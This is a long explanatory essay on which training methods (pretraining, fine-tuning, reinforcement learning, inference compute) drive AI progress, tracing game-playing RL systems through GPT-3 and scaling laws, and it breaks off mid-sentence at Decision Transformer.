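# Which training paradigms drive AI progress, and how the balance has shifted since large language models

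## The ways of training an AI model, and how to tell which one caused an improvement

Developers build a modern AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, in stages. A neural network (a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights) first learns to predict a huge body of text, code or video. Developers then train it further on chosen examples of good answers and reward it when it does a task well. Once the model is in use, it can also use more or less computation for each answer. These methods have all improved since the first large language models appeared, often in the same year and in the same product. Researchers disagree about how much of the progress each one explains.

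People who argue about which training methods drive AI progress are often answering different questions. Some are asking what caused past gains, some what is improving fastest now, and some what would be enough for general AI, meaning a system that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do. The answers can differ because a method might account for most of one year's gains and then stall, and a method that would never produce general AI by itself might still be necessary.

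### Prediction and its loss

Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage. A program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position the model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model sees the first three words, and what matters is the probability it gave to "chocolate". The training procedure then nudges the weights so that the token that really came next would get a little more. Over a text of N tokens, the quantity it pushes down is

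L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability the model gave to the actual token xₜ after seeing all the earlier ones. This is the pretraining loss, also known as cross-entropy or log-perplexity, and lower is better. A token the model was certain of adds nothing to the sum. One to which it gave 50% adds 0.69, and one to which it gave 1% adds 4.6, so confident mistakes are expensive.

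Suppose a model gives the right tokens in a three-token text probabilities of 50%, 25% and 12.5%. The negative natural logs of these are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, and their average, 1.39, is the loss. Computing e^(−1.39) converts the loss back to a probability of 25%, the geometric mean of the three. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists OpenAI's loss figures on a test set of the company's own code, including about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 for a much later model. If these are also natural logs, the geometric mean probability of the right token was about 37% for the first model and 47% for the second.

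The drop in loss from 0.99 to 0.76 may look small for several years' work, but it can also be understood in terms of compression. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) writes the same formula with logs in base 2, which gives the average number of bits per token needed to store the text exactly with the model's help. A loss of 0.99 is 1.43 bits per token, and a loss of 0.76 is 1.10. Models make the easy savings early, by learning spelling and grammar. To save more, a model has to learn whatever else helps it predict the next token, which in code includes what the program is supposed to do.

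Loss is still an average over tokens, so a comma counts as much as the key step in a proof. Pretraining loss follows predictable curves as models grow, but scores on particular tasks have been much harder to forecast, which is the starting point of *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2025). Loss is also hard to compare between companies, because different data and different ways of cutting text into tokens change the number, as the blog Don't Worry About the Vase points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026), Ivanov gives the extreme case of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity no matter how capable it is. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the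 frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards. This is the most important limitation when dividing credit between training methods.

### What developers do after pretraining

A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. It is trained to continue text, so it may well follow a question with more questions, as in an exam paper, instead of answering it. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the model to answer by training it on chosen examples of good answers. The objective is still prediction, and only the data changes. When the examples come from another model, SFT is a form of distillation, and it can transfer abilities that the other model acquired through a different kind of training.

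Mid-training comes between pretraining and reinforcement learning. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) keep the pretraining objective during this stage but narrow the data towards the skills they will later reward in reinforcement learning. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) describes an earlier version of mid-training as continued pretraining on a small, high-quality set of reasoning examples. The boundaries between stages are loose, and two companies may assign the same data to different stages.

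Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no text to imitate. The model gets a problem x and writes an attempt y, and a person or program gives the attempt a reward r. Training changes the weights to increase the expected reward,

J = E[r(x, y)]

which is the average over problems and over the attempts the model might make, each weighted by how likely the model is to make it. In one common version, the model writes, say, eight solutions to a mathematics problem, and a checker finds that two end in the right answer. Those two get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, for an average of 0.25. The training procedure then makes the tokens of the two successes more likely and those of the six failures less likely, in proportion to each attempt's distance from the average. If all eight fail, every attempt sits exactly at the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. So RL depends on a model that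 already succeeds now and then, and that first trickle of success has to come from earlier training.

RL has two main varieties, which differ in where the reward comes from. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model that has learned what people prefer scores the attempts. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the answer, which works for mathematics and coding but is much harder to arrange for something like a history essay.

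Inference compute is the computation a model uses when it answers. Most of it goes into the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer, or into making several attempts and choosing among them. It doesn't change the model's weights, but its effect is hard to separate from that of RL, because developers used RL to teach models to make good use of long chains of thought. A gain that people credit to RL may appear only when the model is also allowed to write longer answers. The model usually also has a harness, the software that lets it run programs or open files. According to Raschka, pretraining gives the model knowledge, SFT and RLVR let it access that knowledge, and the harness lets it apply it.

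The terms "generative AI" and "reinforcement learning" can therefore apply to the same model. "Generative" refers to what a model produces, which is new text, images, video or code rather than, for example, a label for a photograph. "Reinforcement learning" refers to how developers trained it. A chatbot that learned to write proofs through RLVR fits both terms. A base model is generative but was trained without RL, while a program that learned chess from its own wins and losses is a product of RL that few people would call generative. The important distinction here is between learning by prediction and learning from reward.

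### Measuring what a model can do

Loss is a poor measure of finished answers, so researchers also count solved problems. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 2%, the chance of at least one success in 128 attempts is about 92%.

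Two models could both score 50% at pass@1 even if one solves every problem half the time and the other always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. At pass@128, the first would score practically 100%, while the second would still score 50%. A large k therefore comes closer to measuring which problems a model can solve at all, even if unreliably, so researchers use it to test whether RL adds any abilities that the base model lacked.

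A high pass@128 is of limited use to someone who cannot tell which of the 128 answers is right. Lucky guesses can also raise the score. On a question with 100 equally plausible answers, blind guessing succeeds at least once in 128 tries about 72% of the time. Zhang and colleagues guard against this by counting an attempt as correct only if the answer and every reasoning step are right, but they can do so because they generated the problems themselves and know every step.

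For comparisons over several years a single test will not do. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* puts the time a benchmark (a standard test) takes to saturate at one to three years, after which the best models all score near the top. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is that research organisation's answer, a single score that Epoch AI computed in mid-2026 from 41 benchmarks. Each model has a capability C, each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness a, and the expected score is

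1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together. Models that took several of the same tests link the old benchmarks to the new ones. The units are arbitrary: Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and requires at least four benchmark results before it scores a model. In its list of September 2026, Epoch AI has the original GPT-4 at 126 and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, at 162.

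The ECI can be low for a model that excels in one narrow field and too high for a model tuned to popular benchmarks. Scores also change when Epoch refits the index. Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.99 in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and 153.06 in the later list. Treating equal steps on the scale as equal gains in capability assumes that the curve above is right for every benchmark. The ECI also measures the finished product, so it combines the effects of pretraining, RL and inference compute.

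### Why credit does not simply divide

The question of what percentage of progress came from RL may have no single answer, even for someone who knows everything about the models. In an invented example, a developer can improve pretraining, add RL, or do both, and then gives each resulting model the same test.

| Invented scores | Without RL | With RL |
|---|---|---|
| Old pretraining | 10 | 25 |
| Better pretraining | 20 | 60 |

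The two improvements together add 50 points, but RL's share of that gain depends on the order in which they are added. If RL comes first, it adds 15 points (from 10 to 25), or 30% of the gain. If it comes second, it adds 40 (from 20 to 60), or 80%. Credit can also be measured by how much of the gain would be lost without each improvement. That is 80% for RL and 70% for the better pretraining, which adds up to 150%. Two people can therefore credit most of the progress to different methods and both be right.

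Averaging over the two orders gives RL 55%. This is a reasonable way to divide credit, but it doesn't predict what would happen if the developer stopped using either method. The shares also depend on the scale. If we measure ability by the logarithm of the score, RL's share is 51% when it comes first and 61% when it comes second, so most of the disagreement between the two orders disappears. Nobody knows which scale is the true one for AI ability, so a percentage calculated in ECI points partly reflects the choice of scale.

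Real models behave like this. Zhang and colleagues trained small models on made-up arithmetic problems that put the same calculations into different settings, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. They varied how much of the pretraining data used one of these settings, always in its simplest form. They then applied the same RL to every version, so any difference in the results came from the pretraining data. When that setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, RL did not transfer the model's skill to it. At 1% it did, even on problems ten times as long as those the model had been trained on in that setting.

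### The kinds of evidence

Evidence about real progress comes from controlled experiments, comparisons that hold one stage fixed, breaks in trends, spending and expert judgment. Only controlled experiments let researchers set every stage themselves, but they are less realistic. The models of Zhang and colleagues, for example, had 100 million weights, a tiny fraction of a leading model's, and were trained only on synthetic arithmetic.

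Some released models can be compared with one training stage held fixed. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on the same base model as its earlier V3, and R1 scores 6.6 points higher on Epoch's list. R1 also writes far longer chains of thought, so that difference reflects RL and inference compute together. Ivanov makes a similar comparison statistically. Across 19 reasoning models with publicly available weights, ECI rose by 6.9 points a year at equal base-model loss, about half as fast as the best such models improved overall. This estimate is useful, but it covers "everything that loss does not capture", which is much broader than RL. It also assumes that a year of such improvements adds as many points to a weak base model as to a strong one, which is false in the invented example.

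A trend break is a date at which progress changes speed. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tests for one by fitting several curves to past scores and checking which best predicts scores left out of the fit. Identifying the cause of a break is harder. Epoch finds that the ECI's growth rate nearly doubled in April 2024 and notes that this roughly coincides with reasoning models and more RL, but the first reasoning model came out that September. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, observed in November 2026 that only OpenAI had sped up then, and that Anthropic had its own speed-up in late 2025. Anthropic's speed-up could be a delayed effect of RL, or the result of AI coding agents speeding up the research. Different measures can also break at different times. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*,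 calculate that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026, but the ECI shows no matching break.

The amount of computation developers devote to a training method shows how much they expected it to help, which is weaker evidence than how much it did help. Comparing methods this way also requires a common unit. By the conversion that Zhang and colleagues use, one RL problem with six attempts takes as much computation as ordinary training on about 20,000 tokens, so training on even a small RL dataset can take a lot of computation.

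Experts inside AI companies, who have seen training runs that outsiders have not, disagree, at least in emphasis, about where models' capabilities come from. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, holds that other methods are mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), Kaplan reports that large-scale RL brought big gains on the ECI with almost no change in loss, and concludes that loss misses much of what makes models capable. Pachocki was proposing that companies use loss to set shared limits on AI development, and Kaplan was assessing that proposal, so the policy question probably affected what each of them emphasized.

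## 2013 to 2019: reinforcement learning as the expected road to general AI

Pachocki, who argued in 2026 that most of a model's intelligence comes from prediction, had earlier helped build one of the best-known reinforcement learning systems of the 2010s, a program that beat the world champions at a video game. Before large language models, the AI results that drew the most attention were reinforcement learning systems that played games. They came mainly from OpenAI and from DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, and many of the researchers who built them hoped to extend the same methods to almost everything else.

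### Learning Atari from the score

The period began with DeepMind's Deep Q-Network (DQN). In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues gave it the screen images from seven Atari 2600 console games, a list of possible joystick actions, and the change in score after each action. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, describes the major achievement as going directly from raw pixels to actions, without hand-designed features.

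DQN learned a number Q(s, a) for each action a in each situation s. This is the total reward the program can expect if it takes that action and plays as well as possible afterwards, with later rewards counting for slightly less. The ideal values obey the Bellman equation,

Q(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation, the maximum is over the next actions a′, and γ is a discount just below 1. Training uses the right-hand side as a target for the left. Suppose hitting an alien earns 1 point, the network values the best next action at 5, and γ is 0.99. The target is then 5.95, and if the network had predicted 4, training nudges its estimate up. Part of the target is the network's own estimate, so the targets are poor at first and keep moving. To steady the process, Mnih and colleagues stored the last million frames and trained on random samples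 from them.

Training ran for 10 million frames, which is at least 46 hours of play at the console's 60 frames a second. DQN beat all earlier methods on six of the seven games and a human expert on three.

### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no program can examine every continuation. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) introduced AlphaGo, which began by imitating people. Over about three weeks of training on 50 graphics chips (GPUs), a network learned to predict the next move in 160,000 games between strong players on an online server. This is much like pretraining, with moves instead of tokens. The network matched the human move 57% of the time, against 44% for the best earlier system.

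Reinforcement learning came next and took one day on the same number of chips. The network played 1.28 million games against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Afterwards it won more than 80% of its games against the version that had only imitated people. Silver and colleagues then trained a separate value network to predict the winner from a position, using 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game. AlphaGo chose its moves with Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure that used both kinds of network to explore promising continuations. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015, and a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

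It is hard to say how much of this was due to reinforcement learning. In the search, a network trained only to imitate people worked better than the one strengthened by reinforcement learning. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people consider a varied set of good moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. Training the value network on the stronger network's games did help. Search also mattered a great deal. On the Elo scale, where a lead of 230 points means winning about 79% of games, the imitation network playing alone scored 1,517 and the complete program on one machine scored 2,890.

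*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) described AlphaGo Zero, which trained without human games, starting from random play with only the rules. Later that year, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) extended the method, now called AlphaZero, to chess and shogi (Japanese chess).

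AlphaZero's single network outputs p, a probability for each possible move, and v, a forecast of the result from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Suppose the network gives move A 60% and move B 10%. Before moving, the program runs 800 simulations. Each one follows a line of play from the current position until it reaches a new position, which the network evaluates. The simulations favour moves with a high p, moves that have led to good evaluations so far, and moves that they have rarely tried. If the positions after B keep getting good evaluations, the search tries B more often. It might end up trying B 500 times and A 200 times. Those counts give a new set of probabilities, π, with 62.5% for B and 25% for A. These are usually better than the network's own probabilities because the search also evaluates positions that could follow each move.

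The program picks its moves from π for both sides until the game ends and the rules give a result, z. Training then changes the weights θ to reduce

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) ln p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The (z − v)² term pulls the forecast towards the real result. The sum over moves pulls the network's probabilities towards those of the search, so that next time the network gives B a higher probability before any search. The remaining term keeps the weights small. The next search starts from better probabilities and forecasts, so it finds moves that the previous search would have missed. The network learns to imitate those, and the cycle repeats. It can start from random play because finished games have a definite winner. Forecasts can become accurate near the end of the game first and then for earlier positions.

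The sum over moves is a cross-entropy, like the pretraining loss. In this sense AlphaZero was also learning to predict, but it predicted the moves of a player slightly better than itself, which improved whenever the network did.

AlphaGo Zero overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol after 36 hours. After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play it beat that version 100–0. A larger network then trained for 40 days on 29 million games, and Silver and colleagues rated it against its predecessors:

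| Program | Used human games | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, version that beat Fan Hui | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Lee Sedol | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | No | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | No | 3,055 |

Even without using search to look ahead, the network was almost as strong as the whole program that had beaten Fan Hui. Search added another 2,130 Elo points, an early sign of how much inference compute could improve performance.

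AlphaZero's chess version played 44 million games against itself in nine hours, using 5,000 of Google's AI chips to generate the games. It then won 28 games and lost none in a 100-game match against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion. The shogi version won 90 of 100 games against the leading program, Elmo.

Silver and colleagues also ran something close to a controlled experiment comparing imitation with reward. They trained a second network of the same design to predict human moves. It was stronger at first and remained better at predicting those moves, but the self-taught player beat it within 24 hours of training. The result clearly favours reinforcement learning, at least in Go. But self-play can produce as many games as the available computing power allows, while the supply of expert human games is limited.

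### OpenAI Five and AlphaStar

Dota 2, a video game for two teams of five, hides most of the map and runs in real time, whereas Go players see the whole board and take turns. A game of Dota 2 takes about 20,000 decisions. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, a program trained to play the game without tree search. The team used a standard algorithm that makes actions more likely when they turn out better than expected. The program played 80% of its games against its current self and 20% against older versions. Rewarding only wins would have given very infrequent feedback, so the team used their knowledge of the game to add rewards for things like collecting resources.

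OpenAI Five trained on a new scale, processing about two million frames, or at least 18 hours of play, every two seconds for 180 days spread over ten months. Training used about 770 petaflop/s-days of compute, or 6.7 × 10²² calculations. In April 2019 it beat the world champions, OG, 2–0. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, although that counts the many games people abandoned. It played with only 17 of the game's 117 characters, and fixed scripts decided the order in which it bought items.

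DeepMind's AlphaStar played StarCraft II, a war game with similar difficulties. It went back to using human data, first imitating recorded games and then learning from winning and losing. According to Berner and colleagues, AlphaStar trained in a league whose members learned to beat particular other members. This guards against cycling through the same strategies, as a rock-paper-scissors player would by learning only to beat the last opponent. Each agent in the January 2019 version played the equivalent of up to 200 years of StarCraft. By October, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of the human players on the official server.

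Developers used human knowledge in both Dota and StarCraft, which are harder games than Go, even though AlphaGo Zero had made such knowledge look dispensable. In Dota they chose the rewards by hand, and in StarCraft they used recorded human games.

### Why the methods stayed in games

A reinforcement learning program can't learn until it receives some reward. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player must get past ladders and traps to reach a key before scoring any points, and DQN explored largely by pressing buttons at random. If the first reward required ten particular actions in a row out of 18 possible ones, random play would find it about once in 3.6 trillion attempts. The real game is easier than that, but still too hard for random exploration. Hosu and Rebedea (2016), in *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, got much better results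 by starting the program from points that human players had reached. According to DeepMind (2020), all earlier deep reinforcement learning agents had consistently failed at four of the 57 standard Atari games, including Montezuma's Revenge. The company's Agent57 passed the human baseline that year.

Self-play largely avoids this problem in two-player games, because one side usually wins however badly both play, and the opponent is always about the right strength. But when a program tries to write a history essay or run a business, most early attempts fail, and there is often no automatic way to tell which of two failures was better.

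These methods also needed a simulator. AlphaZero used the exact rules of each game both to play and to look ahead. Berner and colleagues expected their approach to work for any two-team, zero-sum game that a developer could run in hundreds of thousands of copies at once. This was a bold claim in 2019, but it doesn't cover most of the work people do for a living. AlphaZero played 44 million games to learn chess. Attempting a one-minute task in the real world that many times, one after another, would take 84 years. This is why engineering speed-ups, such as running many games in parallel, were so important to these projects.

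Skill in one game was also of little use in another. AlphaZero used one algorithm for chess, shogi and Go, with a new network trained from scratch for each. Mnih and colleagues likewise used one design for all their Atari games but trained a separate network for each. Even within one game, the OpenAI team had to develop a technique they called "surgery" to carry over the network's skills when Dota's publisher changed the rules or the team changed its own program. They used it more than twenty times. A new network trained only on the final setup needed about a fifth of the computation and beat the original in 98% of games.

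### What researchers expected

In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues at DeepMind argued for reward over imitation because expert data is expensive, often unavailable, and may limit a program to the experts' level, while a program that learns from its own experience can in principle go further. The earlier AlphaGo paper ended with the hope of reaching human-level performance in other domains that seemed intractable, and DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, spoke of moving on to protein folding and materials. At OpenAI, Berner and colleagues called games "stepping stones" towards real-world problems and expected scale to matter even more as the tasks got harder.

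Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, disagreed about where most of the learning would come from. At the NIPS machine learning conference in 2016, according to the news site Synced, he compared intelligence to a cake in which unsupervised learning, meaning prediction from unlabelled data, was the bulk, supervised learning was the icing, and reinforcement learning was the cherry on top. He ranked them by how much feedback each provides, which matters because a large network has many weights to set. *A Path to AI* (LeCun, 2017) puts the feedback at a few bits for some samples in reinforcement learning, 10 to 10,000 bits per sample in supervised learning, and millions of bits per sample when a machine predicts future frames of video.

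A win, draw or loss carries at most 1.6 bits, so the results of AlphaZero's 44 million chess games would fit into about 9 megabytes. AlphaZero had more than results to learn from because its search also produced a target for every position, with a probability for each move. But that depends on having a simulator, which was missing outside games. LeCun similarly argued in his slides that reinforcement learning without a model of the environment works in games but not really in the real world.

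A bit about who won may be far more useful than a bit about the texture of a wall in a video, so the count of bits doesn't settle the matter. LeCun himself called the bits from prediction unreliable. He was also thinking mainly of video, which got much more space in his slides than text did, and he admitted that researchers were far from a complete solution for it. LeCun (2019) renamed the main layer of the cake "self-supervised learning", which means predicting one part of the data from the rest and also covers the pretraining of language models.

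*Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (Peng, 2019) reports that the roboticist Pieter Abbeel replied with a cake that had many more cherries. Abbeel argued that a system can also learn from failed attempts. If a robot arm misses its target and touches another spot, training can treat that spot as the goal and count the attempt as a success. This gets more feedback from each attempt, but it works best when the goal is something like a location, because any outcome would then have achieved some other goal.

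In March 2019 Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, published *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay that both sides of the debate have quoted ever since. The essay looks back over 70 years of AI and concludes that general methods that use more computation win in the end. In its account, researchers keep building their own knowledge of chess, Go, speech or vision into their systems. This helps for a while, but then progress levels off and a simpler method with far more computation overtakes it. Sutton names two methods that seem to scale without limit, search and learning, and AlphaZero uses both.

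The essay doesn't argue for reinforcement learning in particular. Two of Sutton's four examples are speech recognition and computer vision, where the gains came from learning on large datasets. Whether a language model fits the lesson depends on how one sees its training text. Nobody builds grammar into the model by hand, and it improves with more computation. But Sutton wanted systems that "can discover like we can," not ones that merely contain what people have already discovered, and he later became a prominent critic of language models.

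### Early results from predicting text

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) at OpenAI trained a network only to predict the next byte (roughly, the next character) of Amazon product reviews. They used 82 million reviews, or 38 billion bytes, and trained for about a month on four GPUs. OpenAI Five later used up to 1,536 GPUs just to update its weights.

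One of the network's 4,096 internal units tracked whether a review was positive or negative, even though the network had been given no sentiment labels. This unit alone classified film reviews with 92.3% accuracy, and using all 4,096 units only raised that to 92.9%. When the team fixed the unit at its positive or negative value, the network wrote mostly positive or negative reviews. A plausible explanation is that angry and happy customers go on to use different words, so a network has to track which one is writing to achieve low loss on reviews.

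A simple classifier on top of the network, trained on a few hundred labelled examples, also beat every earlier system on a standard sentiment test of single sentences. But it did poorly on sentences describing pictures, and ten thousand times more labelled data hardly improved its results on Yelp's reviews of businesses. Radford and colleagues attributed this partly to training the network only on product reviews, which contain little about things like hospitality or atmosphere.

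GPT-1, which OpenAI released in June 2018, learned from about 7,000 unpublished books instead. It had 117 million weights and used the transformer, a network design Google researchers had introduced the year before. After pretraining, OpenAI fine-tuned it separately for each of twelve language tasks, and it set new records on nine of them. Until then, researchers had usually designed a different system for each task. GPT-1 showed that one pretrained network could be the starting point for all of them, which was the kind of transfer the game-playing programs lacked.

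GPT-2, from February 2019, had 1.5 billion weights, nearly ten times as many as OpenAI Five, and learned from 8 million web pages. This time the developers tested it without any fine-tuning. On a test of answering questions about a passage, it matched or beat three out of four earlier systems that had trained on the test's 127,000 examples. It was much weaker at summarizing. To get a summary, the developers gave it an article followed by "TL;DR:", which people online write before a summary, and let it continue. By the usual automatic measure, the results were barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article.

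## 2020 to mid-2024: prediction at scale takes the lead

In 2020 OpenAI repeated the GPT-2 experiment with more than a hundred times as many weights. The results were much better, and for the next four years the developers of language models put most of their training computation into predicting text. They used reinforcement learning on a smaller scale, mainly to get the models to follow instructions.

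### GPT-3 and learning from the prompt

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, which was still trained only to predict the next token. It had 175 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens, mostly from web pages. Training takes about six calculations per weight for each token, so GPT-3 needed roughly 3.2 × 10²³ calculations, nearly five times as many as OpenAI Five.

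People could use the trained model in a new way. To get a translation, a user could write a few English sentences with their French versions, add one more English sentence, and let GPT-3 continue. Brown and colleagues called this in-context learning, and it doesn't change the model's weights. They tested GPT-3 with no examples in the prompt (zero-shot), with one example (one-shot), and with as many as would fit, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot).

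On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. The best earlier model that also answered from memory scored 60.5% after fine-tuning on question answering. On LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 76.2% zero-shot and 86.4% few-shot, against a previous best of 68.0%. Some of the gain from examples probably came from showing that the answer must be a single word that ends the sentence, which nothing else in the prompt indicates. But a model has to be capable enough to use the examples. The same kind of prompt lowered the score of the smallest model in the study by almost 20 points.

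GPT-3 was weak at judging whether one sentence follows from another and at some reading comprehension tests. A bug had left some test material in the training data, although Brown and colleagues found little effect on most scores. They left open whether the model learns a task from the examples in the prompt or recognizes one from its pretraining data. Most users soon no longer needed to provide examples, because developers trained later models to respond to a plain request.

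### Scaling laws

A few months before GPT-3, OpenAI had found good reason to expect that a bigger model would do better. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights and found that the pretraining loss followed simple curves:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

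N is the number of weights (also called parameters), D is the number of training tokens, and C is compute in petaflop/s-days. Each curve holds when the other two quantities aren't the bottleneck. Doubling the number of weights cuts the loss by about 5%. Ten times the compute cuts it by 11%, and halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. The returns diminish steeply but predictably, so a company could forecast a model's loss before paying to train it. GPT-3's loss stayed close to the trend. Kaplan and colleagues admitted that they had no solid theory of why the curves hold.

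Training compute, counted here in single calculations, is roughly C = 6ND, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best model size, N, grows as C^0.73 and the best number of tokens, D, only as C^0.27. By their estimate, a developer with ten times the budget should make the model 5.4 times larger but use only 1.9 times as many tokens. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote. Developers followed this advice with DeepMind's Gopher, which had 280 billion weights, and Microsoft and Nvidia's MT-NLG, which had 530 billion. Both trained on about as much text as GPT-3.

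This advice turned out to be wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and concluded that N and D should grow equally, each roughly as C^0.5. Ten times the budget should then buy 3.2 times as many weights and 3.2 times as many tokens. They summed up the loss as

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

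The 1.69 is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from having too few weights, and the third is the extra loss from too little data.

Their recommendations work out at about 20 tokens per weight. Putting D = 20N into C = 6ND gives C = 120N², or N = √(C/120). Gopher's budget was about 5.9 × 10²³ calculations, so the best model would have 70 billion weights and train on 1.4 trillion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues built that model and called it Chinchilla. Their formula shows why the exchange was worth making:

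| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Loss from too few weights | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Loss from too little data | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Predicted total loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Despite a difference of only 0.05, Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0%. In 2021, human forecasters had expected the best score in June 2023 to be 63.4%. Chinchilla's gain is one of the clearest examples in the history of large models of improvement from better pretraining alone, though not a perfect one. Hoffmann and colleagues also changed the optimizer, the procedure that updates the weights, and they warned that using four times as much text leaves more room for test questions to leak into the training data.

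Later work mostly supported Chinchilla and explained why the earlier advice was wrong. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attributed much of the discrepancy to Kaplan and colleagues using small models and leaving out embedding weights, which turn tokens into numbers and make up a large share of a small model. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) reports a close replication of the Kaplan experiment, corrected one step at a time. The exponent for N was 0.70 after counting the computation in the last layer, 0.60 after fixing the warm-up at the start of training, and 0.52 after tuning the optimizer.

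Taken literally, Chinchilla's formula favours a model of only about 40 billion weights for Gopher's budget. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the fitting procedure had stopped too early and that the published constants were rounded too coarsely, so the losses in the table are only illustrative. Their corrected fit agreed with the DeepMind team's two other methods. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) and *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) also support increasing the number of weights and the amount of data together.

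The formula is least reliable when a model is very large or very small for its data. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) attribute this to adding the terms for model size and data as if they didn't affect each other. They raise the sum of these terms to a fitted power before adding the constant, which reduces the errors by a factor of 1.5 to 3. At the scale of the leading models, the two formulas can give recommended ratios of tokens to weights that differ a hundredfold.

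Many developers had by then stopped aiming for the cheapest training run anyway, because a company also pays every time somebody uses the model, and a smaller model costs less to run. A developer might want the quality of a 30-billion-weight Chinchilla model and expect it to process 10 trillion tokens in use. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) calculates that training a 13.6-billion-weight model on 2.84 times as much data would then save 28% of the total computation. Meta went much further with the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3, trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 1,900 per weight.

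Kaplan and colleagues had also calculated that their curves would become inconsistent at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days of training compute, give or take a factor of ten. They suggested that models might by then have extracted all the reliable information in text. Chinchilla used about 6,800 petaflop/s-days, and later models used far more and kept improving.

### Treating reinforcement learning as prediction

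While language models improved, some researchers asked whether prediction could also solve problems previously tackled with reinforcement learning. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) tested this in offline reinforcement learning, where a program learns from a fixed set of recorded games and can't try actions itself.

They turned each recorded game into a sequence, much like a text:

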